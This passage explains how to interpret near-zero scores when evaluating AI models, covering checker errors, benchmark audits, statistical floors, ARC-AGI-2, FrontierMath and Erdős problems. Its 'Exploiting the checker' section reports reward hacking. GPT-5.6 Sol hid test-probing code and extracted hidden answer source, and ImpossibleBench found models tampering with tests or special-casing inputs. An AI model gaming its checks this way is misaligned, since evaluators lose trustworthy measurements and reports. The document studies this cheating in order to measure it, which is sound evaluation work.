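When s is 1%, the false-accept term has a weight of 0.98 and the false-reject term a weight of 0.0001, so people should spend nearly all their marking time on wrong answers. If a is 2%, they would need to mark about 3,200 wrong answers to reduce the false-accept term's contribution to the standard error to 0.25 percentage points.

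When successes are rare, it takes much less work for people to mark every accepted attempt themselves. If the checker accepts 30 of 1,000 attempts, they can mark all 30, and the value of a no longer matters. If they also check 100 of the 970 rejected attempts and find no right answers, up to about 3% of the rejected attempts could still be right, which is about as many as the checker accepted.

Evaluators sometimes measure a judging model's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says this is valid only if the error rates are the same for both models. They may well differ, because a stronger model's wrong answers are often harder to spot.

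### Wrong solutions that pass

#### Weak unit tests

Unit tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests determine whether each change works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An agent-assisted review marked about 30 of them (4.1%) as having tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers gave about 69 tasks (9.4%) that label.

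These figures count vulnerable tasks and are not false-accept rates, since a weak test can still reject the wrong solutions a model submits. A model could still score 9.4% by passing all 69 of these tasks with incomplete fixes and failing everything else.

#### Agents that do nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the company's database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies.

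In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replies also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of the tasks in the original tests. If a task requires only a trivial piece of text, such as "4", an agent can also pass by sending random replies or all the data it has.

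Doing nothing is a spurious success under the definition used here, because it would fail if the ticket were refundable. Requiring consistent success doesn't expose it. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%, but the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is the same for every k.

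Running such an agent takes almost no time and gives a floor for the test, much as random guessing does for multiple choice. Subtracting the 38% would be unfair to a competent agent, which passes the same tasks by correctly refusing. Reporting the other 62% of tasks separately is more informative. An agent that does nothing on the 38% and succeeds on 5% of the rest would score 41% overall, which hides how rarely it can complete a task that requires action. Dropping the 38% altogether would hide the mistakes of an agent that grants refunds it should refuse. A better fix is to also check that the agent told the customer about the refusal.

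#### Judging models and empty replies

Judging models can approve replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten generic replies, which it calls master keys, on various judging models and datasets. GPT-4o accepted a reply consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, in up to 35% of cases. Models trained specifically for judging did better but still accepted some. The team then trained its own judging models to reject such replies, and these accepted almost none.

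The 35% is the worst case among several datasets, and a model taking a test rarely answers with just a colon. But a run that crashes or is cut off may leave an empty or partial reply, and a checker that accepts such replies will mark the failure as correct. Running a few hundred empty and irrelevant replies through the checker before the test would reveal this problem. It wouldn't show how the checker treats plausible wrong answers, and neither does the near-zero rate of the retrained judging models.

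### Exploiting the checker

A capable model may look for a checker's weaknesses. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, defines cheating on its tasks as improving results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

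One way to measure such behaviour is to give models tasks that have no honest solution. Suppose the instructions are to write a function that adds two numbers, but a unit test passes only if 2 + 2 returns 5. Code that follows the instructions fails, so a model can pass only by adding a special case for that input or tampering with the test. Since s is zero by design, the score identity reduces to score = a, and every success counts towards the cheating rate.

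*ImpossibleBench* (2025) turned existing coding tasks into impossible ones like this. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. A false-accept rate measured on a weaker model may therefore be too low for a stronger one, which is another reason not to reuse error rates between models.

A model may cheat at a different rate on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones. If it cheats only after its honest attempts have failed, it will rarely cheat on easy tasks. But for a model that scores near zero, most items are impossible in practice, so its cheating rate on impossible tasks may be a fair guide to its rate on the benchmark. METR notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats.

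#### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can depend on the treatment of cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
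| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is safer, but treats the model as unable to solve a task it might have solved without cheating. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations far beyond the longest task.

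METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

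How cheating is scored matters just as much on a test with low scores. Suppose a model honestly solves 3 of 100 items, cheats on 60 and fails the rest. Its score is 3% if cheating counts as failure, 7.5% (3 out of 40) if those items are left out, and 63% if cheating counts as success. The 7.5% may be too high or too low for the whole test, depending on whether the model cheated on the hardest items. Running the 60 items again after closing the loopholes would give a better estimate than any rule for scoring them.

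### Right solutions that fail

False rejects make a model look less capable than it is. If they are spread evenly across items, they lower the score in proportion to their rate, but they lower it more when they are concentrated on the items the model can solve.

#### Unit tests that ask for too much

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three expert engineers reviewed each candidate, partly to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

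The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

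The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, though the other 362 may contain more. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, a model could honestly score at most 83.6%, slightly above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. Some models pass such tests anyway, and OpenAI treats this as a sign of leakage when the model supplies a name it had no other way to know.

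OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The agent-assisted review judged 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Besides overly strict tests and tests with low coverage, the reviewers found task descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. They examined only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed faults in the rest.

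A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not call broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Low-coverage tests, leakage or lucky guesses at unstated requirements could explain some of these passes. The engineers may also have called some sound tasks broken.

These audits affect how to interpret scores near the top much more than scores near zero. If a weak model could solve 5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, spread evenly across the set, losing credit for the 82 faulty problems would lower its score only to 4.2%.

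#### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys can do far more harm on a test made of questions that models have failed. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model can correctly answer 80% of them. The test makers drop every question that the model appears to get right. Of the 950 questions with a right key, 190 remain. All 50 with a wrong key also remain, because the model's right answers to them are marked wrong. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). The model is right on 40 of the remaining questions, or 17% of the test, but if it gives the same answers again, it scores zero.

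Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts by models, and about 13,000 questions that the models had failed went on to human review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

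FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, later examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using a literature-search agent and independent experts. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The test's makers did their own check and estimated the error rate at about 18%. Neither figure is exact, because experts can disagree about what a paper proves, and the figures should not be applied to subjects such as mathematics.

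If wrong keys affected 18% of a model's right answers, a true rate of 5% would appear as 4.1%. The loss could be much greater for models used to select the questions, as in the filtering example. Questions with correct keys were dropped when these models answered them correctly, so their remaining right answers will tend to be on questions with wrong keys. An evaluator can look for this by examining the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

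By May 2026, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 35% before the correction to 72.5% after it. The two numbers come from different reports, so other changes may have contributed. The errors affected 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. A model that solves 72.5% of sound problems and gets no credit on faulty ones would score about 45% on the original set. The errors could therefore account for most of the rise, but probably not all of it.

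Digital Applied also reports that every model tested when FrontierMath launched in 2024 scored below 2%. The errors can't have lowered those scores much. Even if the checker had rejected every right answer on 42% of the problems, a score of 2% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.4%, assuming the models did equally well on sound and faulty problems.

#### Format rules and token limits

A model can also lose credit for a right answer because of how it submits it. For FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python program that returns the answer. The program must have a particular name, print nothing, contain no comments and return the specified type of object. It must also finish within 30 seconds, so a correct formula that takes a minute to evaluate may get no credit.

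Looser matching rules reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones. The judging model for Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, can match a decimal with an equivalent fraction, but it also makes mistakes. For numbers and simple formulas, a program can avoid these mistakes by converting the submitted and reference answers to a standard form before comparing them.

FrontierMath also limits each attempt to a million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message or score zero. Running out of tokens isn't a false reject, because the checker never received a right answer, but a token limit can still have a large effect on a score. When Taşaltı and colleagues allowed longer solutions, two models' pass@64 more than doubled.

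A forced submission can instead raise the score, since a model that would otherwise have kept working may guess correctly. Evaluators can separate these cases by recording why each attempt ended. If 40 of a model's 97 failures on a 100-item test hit the token limit and another 10 had invalid formatting, only 47 were wrong answers that the checker could read. Rerunning the 40 with a higher limit, and correcting the format of the 10 without changing their content, would show how much of the low score came from the token limit and formatting rules.

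## When a few percent above zero is evidence of competence

A single success rules out a success rate of zero, but it could be a lucky guess. To be evidence of competence, a score has to exceed the rate a from the score identity, which includes leaked answers and false accepts as well as guesses.

### Comparing the score with the floor

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 items and gets three right. If 1% of attempts succeed spuriously, a model with no ability would get at least three right about 8% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance falls to about 0.015%.

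These percentages are not the probability that the model was guessing, because they say nothing about how well competence would explain the result. A likelihood ratio includes both explanations. It divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. For an expected score of 3% against a floor f, the ratio for three successes in 100 is:

likelihood ratio = (0.03/f)^3 × (0.97/(1 − f))^97

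| Floor | Chance of 3 or more successes at the floor | Likelihood ratio, 3% against the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 1,550 to 1 |
| 1% | 7.9% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 2% | 32% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3% | 58% | 1 to 1 |

The same three successes almost rule out luck in the first row but are close to worthless as evidence against it in the third. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns about small changes near zero for a similar reason, since the test has a floor of several percent.

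The ratios in the table somewhat overstate the evidence for competence, because they use 3%, the rate that fits the result best. An evaluator who had no rate in mind beforehand should average over the plausible ones. If a competent model's expected score is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 10%, the ratios fall to about 670 to 1 for a floor of 0.1% and 1.6 to 1 for a floor of 1%.

#### Prior plausibility

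By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has an ability after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that the model has the ability, or odds of 1 to 9, three successes raise that chance to only about 29% against a floor of 1%, but to over 99% against a floor of 0.1%.

A sceptic who starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the model is competent would reach about 61% after seeing the stronger result. The two evaluators still disagree about the model, even though they agree on the evidence. They could reduce their disagreement by looking at the model's results on easier versions of the task. A few successes on the hard items are much more likely to reflect competence if the model also solves half of the easier ones than if it fails them all.

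The ratio also compares only the explanations the evaluator includes. If the answers to three of the 100 items leaked, a model with no ability would be expected to score 3%. The ratio of competence to that leak is then at most 1 to 1 for a score of three in 100, so the score does not favour competence. Adding more items from the same leaked source would not help to distinguish the two.

#### An uncertain floor

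Evaluators rarely know the floor exactly, and a small doubt about it can greatly weaken the evidence of competence. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the floor is 0.1% but allows a 10% chance that it is 1%, perhaps because nobody has tested the checker on plausible wrong answers. The probability of three successes without ability is then the weighted average of the probabilities under the two floors. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% floor, so the ratio drops from 1,550 to 1 to less than 40 to 1.

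Measuring the checker's false-accept rate directly is a more informative way to estimate the floor than running a weak model through the same test. Suppose the weak model scores 0 out of 100 and the stronger one scores 3. Even if both had the same success rate, all three successes would fall to the stronger model about 12% of the time, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the stronger model is better. If the checker accepts one of 1,000 wrong answers, the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-accept rate is about 0.56%. At that rate, the chance of three or more false accepts in 100 attempts is only about 2%.

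### The 5% convention of ARC-AGI-2

Some evaluators use a fixed cut-off instead of a calculated floor. Chollet and colleagues say that scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 are generally not treated as meaningful, because they probably come from "noise-level heuristics or incidental pattern fits". In their experience, a consistent signal appears only above 5%.

An incidental fit is a wrong rule that happens to produce the right grid, like the rule about the second-smallest number that Claude Sonnet 4 gave for a ConceptARC puzzle. The term can't mean blind guessing, because a three-by-three grid with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways and a model gets only two tries at each. Nobody can calculate from the answer format how often incidental fits happen.

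Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 competition, scored 1.6% on the semi-private set, or about two of its 120 tasks. The leading methods in 2020 were forms of brute-force program search, and Chollet and colleagues had removed every task that the 2020 entrants solved. Some of Icecuber's successes may well be genuine in the sense used here, since a search can find the right rule. But 1.6% is a reasonable, if rough, floor for crediting a model with more than search.

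In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the same tasks at its medium setting. The nearest whole-task score is 4 of 120, or 3.3%, which has a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 8.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval starts lower, at 0.9%. Both intervals include both 5% and Icecuber's 1.6%.

#### For and against a fixed threshold

The convention is better justified than its informal wording suggests. If the floor is 1.6%, a model at the floor would solve four or more of 120 tasks about 13% of the time, but six or more (5%) only about 1.3% of the time. So for this set of tasks, 5% is close to the point where the floor alone becomes an unlikely explanation. Announcing the cut-off in advance also stops developers from arguing afterwards that their own 3% should be an exception.

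A threshold of six correct tasks is not strict enough when evaluators test many models. If 20 independent models all perform at the 1.6% floor, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about 23%.

The main objection is that the same percentage means different things on tests of different lengths. On 20 items, 5% is one success, and a model at the same floor would get at least one about 28% of the time. On 1,000 items, a score of 3% would fall below the 5% cut-off, even though a model at that floor would get 30 or more successes only about once in 1,000 tests. The 5% cut-off is also useless for a test of four-option questions and needlessly high for a test with a floor of 0.01%.

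A 5% cutoff is also unreliable for scores near it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would score below 5% on 120 tasks about 44% of the time. *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, an article from about mid-2025 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports scores of 6.5% for o3 at its high setting and 4.9% for o3-pro, which cost nine times as much per task. The difference is about two tasks, so it would be odd to call one result signal and the other noise.

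A score can be too high to be noise and still be very poor. Four systems in the article scored above 5%, led by Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%, and ARC Prize still described the results as a complete failure.

The convention also leaves out what else is known about a model. At its medium setting, o3 solved 53% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, compared with 17% for Icecuber. This makes it more plausible that o3's few successes on the harder ARC-AGI-2 came from the right rules. Chollet and colleagues themselves gave a prize to CompressARC, a tiny network that scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2 without pretraining. Its scores of 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 gave them good reason to take the method seriously.

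A threshold is therefore a fair rule for a public leaderboard, where few readers will check what produced a score. But when someone has to decide whether a particular ability exists, it is a poor substitute for examining each success, which is practical when there are only four.

#### Later high scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 later rose far above this range. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%, and 54% with outside software that made it refine its answers repeatedly. These later scores don't show that the early 3% was the first sign of this ability.

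The later, higher scores came from different models, with different training and new methods. If developers were going to improve their models anyway, scores would have risen whether the early successes were real or accidental. The rise therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish the two explanations. Chollet and colleagues suspect that some of the increase comes from familiarity with ARC material, but they can't quantify it.

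Evidence about the early score has to come from the early model. An evaluator could rerun o3 on the tasks it solved and check whether it solves them repeatedly, states the right rule, and still succeeds on altered versions. If it does, the 3% reflected real competence, whether or not later models improved.

### Low counts that luck can't easily explain

#### A simulated network attack

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it.

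The 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. This leaves the success rate very uncertain but casts little doubt on whether the model can succeed at all. If each step had a 50% chance of success by luck, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 32 steps would be about 1 in 4 billion. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may skip some of them, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, it is hard to imagine luck alone producing a success rate near 30%.

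The partial results fit this reading. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18, more than the next best model's average of 16. If the model had reached the final state by accident, there would be no reason to expect its failed attempts to get so far.

Even if luck is ruled out, a flaw in the simulation could have offered an unintended shortcut, or the model could have learned something about the simulation in training. AISI's post doesn't describe a check for either, though steady progress through the steps makes a shortcut to the end less likely.

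AISI's May follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, makes a fluke even less likely. It reports that a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The rise from the earlier version's 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two versions with the same success rate would show a rise at least this large about 18% of the time. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one could not finish.

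Ten attempts at one task can't show how a model would do on others. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore limits its claim to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has network access.

#### Two Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Developers have often announced that a model solved one of them, usually without saying how many others it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. Without the number of attempts, readers can't compare the number of successes with any floor.

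Their benchmark is a fixed set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Five models made one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

Two successes in 68 attempts are statistically weak evidence. The confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that fails all 68 could still have a success rate of 4%. The four other models failed all 272 of their attempts, so the checker's false-accept rate is probably no higher than about 1.1%. At that rate, the chance of at least two false accepts in 68 attempts is about 17%.

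A false accept is unlikely because of how the checker works. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and passes Lean's core checking program a second time. The check runs in a separate container, so the model can't tamper with it by altering its own copy of the software. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false accepts to be exceedingly rare.

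A proof can be correct but fail to solve the open problem if the formal statement doesn't match it. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI system wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed, and Epoch was still seeking further expert review when it announced the benchmark. SiliconANGLE (2026) raises the same issue about ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, noting that Lean removes the need to trust the model but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

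This is a serious risk, as an earlier audit shows. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google agent on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, then had mathematicians examine the answers that the agent's own checker considered potentially correct:

| Result | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's checker | 212 | 30.3% |
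| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Answered the question that Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The mathematicians could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212. Fifty answers were valid proofs of a misread or badly worded problem, so formal checking would not have caught them.

Nine of the 13 meaningful answers already existed in the literature. The agent found five of these in published work and, judging by its logs, worked out the other four itself, though it could have learned them in training. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test. Nine solutions had at one point appeared to be new, but that number fell as experts found earlier ones.

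"Open" on the website has often meant only that nobody had found a published solution. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of which had been solved years earlier. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but all ten solutions were already in the literature.

For Astra's two problems, both risks look much smaller. Its proofs establish more than the problems required, which we would not expect from a loophole in the wording. Problem 126 is about the sums of all pairs from a set of n different whole numbers, and how many different primes must divide at least one of those sums. Erdős and Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and the open question was whether it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the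 square root of n.

Problem 74 concerns networks in which every finite part is close to being colourable with two colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however close to two-colourable its parts were. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the parts are close enough to two-colourable.

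An overlooked earlier solution is also less likely than in the Google audit, because most of the chosen problems had received a lot of attention for decades. It is still possible, because the agent had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A forgotten proof in one of those papers would count as a success, and so would an easy combination of known results. Bloom's accounts of the proofs are provisional, and other mathematicians have yet to study them fully.

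Reruns provide the best evidence against a fluke. Astra solved problem 74 in 6 of 6 attempts and problem 126 in 4 of 4, counting the official run. These problems were singled out because Astra solved them in the official run, so a fair count excludes that run. The remaining 5 of 5 and 3 of 3 still point to a dependable ability on both. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four to problem 126, which a model reciting one memorised proof would not produce.

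Across all the attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three other conjectures, two of them in only one of three tries. It resolved one of the three, problem 1, in the official run, but at a cost of $405. Epoch had calculated the cost using another model's lower prices, and when it corrected the error, it excluded this solution for exceeding the $300 limit. The official 3% therefore depends on the budget as well as on Astra's mathematical ability. On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Astra completed 172 attempts without resolving any.

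These results will be harder to reproduce with later models, which may have seen some of the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Every model that Epoch had evaluated by then had a published knowledge cutoff of June or earlier, before any of the solutions appeared. For newer models, evaluators will have to exclude problems solved before the model's cutoff.

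### A procedure for judging a low score

The checks work best in order of cost, since each one leaves fewer successes to explain:

| Step | What it can exclude | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the floor for each answer format, including false accepts | Guessing and known checker errors, if the score is far above the floor | Leaks, unknown checker faults |
| 2. Give an interval and the chance of the result at the floor | Sampling noise as the reason for the gap | Anything that raises the floor itself |
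| 3. Audit every success | False accepts, answers found online, obvious guesses | Remembered solutions, well-disguised guesses |
| 4. Rerun the successful items, as they are and altered | One-off luck, and remembered answers if the altered versions are fair | Skills limited to these kinds of items |
| 5. Test fresh items | Leaks of the old test, a lucky choice of items or model | Familiarity with the general format |

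When scores are low, people can carry out the third step in full. They should also review a sample of the failures, in case the checker rejected correct answers.

#### An invented example

A model takes a chemistry test of 120 items and gets six right, a score of 5.0%. Ten of the items are four-option questions, and the other 110 require a written number. The evaluator gives the checker 1,000 wrong numbers, some of them plausible, and the checker accepts two.

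The multiple-choice items contribute 2.5 expected successes to the floor and the written items about 0.2, for a total of 2.7, or 2.3%. A model with no ability would get six or more items right about 3.5% of the time, so this model's total of six is at best suggestive of ability. The evaluator therefore also looks at each format separately. The model got two multiple-choice items right, slightly fewer than expected from guessing, so these provide no evidence of ability. It also got four of the 110 written items right. The chance of four or more successes on these items at the floor rate is less than 1 in 10,000, and it is still below 1% if the false-accept rate is 0.7%, the top of its interval. The success rate on written items is 3.6%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.0% to 9.0%.

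Luck is now a poor explanation for all four, but the evaluator doesn't yet know what any one of them is. A chemist reads the four transcripts. The evaluator then runs the three items that pass this reading, or leave doubt, 20 more times each, and another 20 times with new numbers that a chemist considers equally hard:

| Item | What the chemist finds | Original, 20 reruns | New numbers, 20 runs | Verdict |
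|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A valid derivation | 17 right | 16 right | Genuine |
| B | A valid derivation | 19 right | 0 right, old answer given 15 times | Remembered |
| C | A wrong answer in the wrong unit | Not run | Not run | False accept |
| D | A right answer with no reason given | 0 right | 0 right | Unresolved |

Item B's reasoning was sound and its answer was stable, so it would have passed every check except the last. Item D was probably a guess, but 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, so the evaluator leaves the question open.

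Finally, the model attempts 200 new items written by the same authors. The checker accepts three answers, which would happen less than 1% of the time at the 0.2% floor. The chemist rejects one. The other two have valid derivations, and the model still solves those items when the numbers change. Both use the same kind of equilibrium calculation as item A. The rate of confirmed successes on new items is 1%, with an interval of 0.1% to 3.6%.

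The evaluator can now say that the model reliably solves at least some equilibrium calculations, and that it solves roughly one in 100 written problems like those in the test. The original 5.0% overstated that rate about fivefold, but the evaluator would have missed a real skill by dismissing it as noise.
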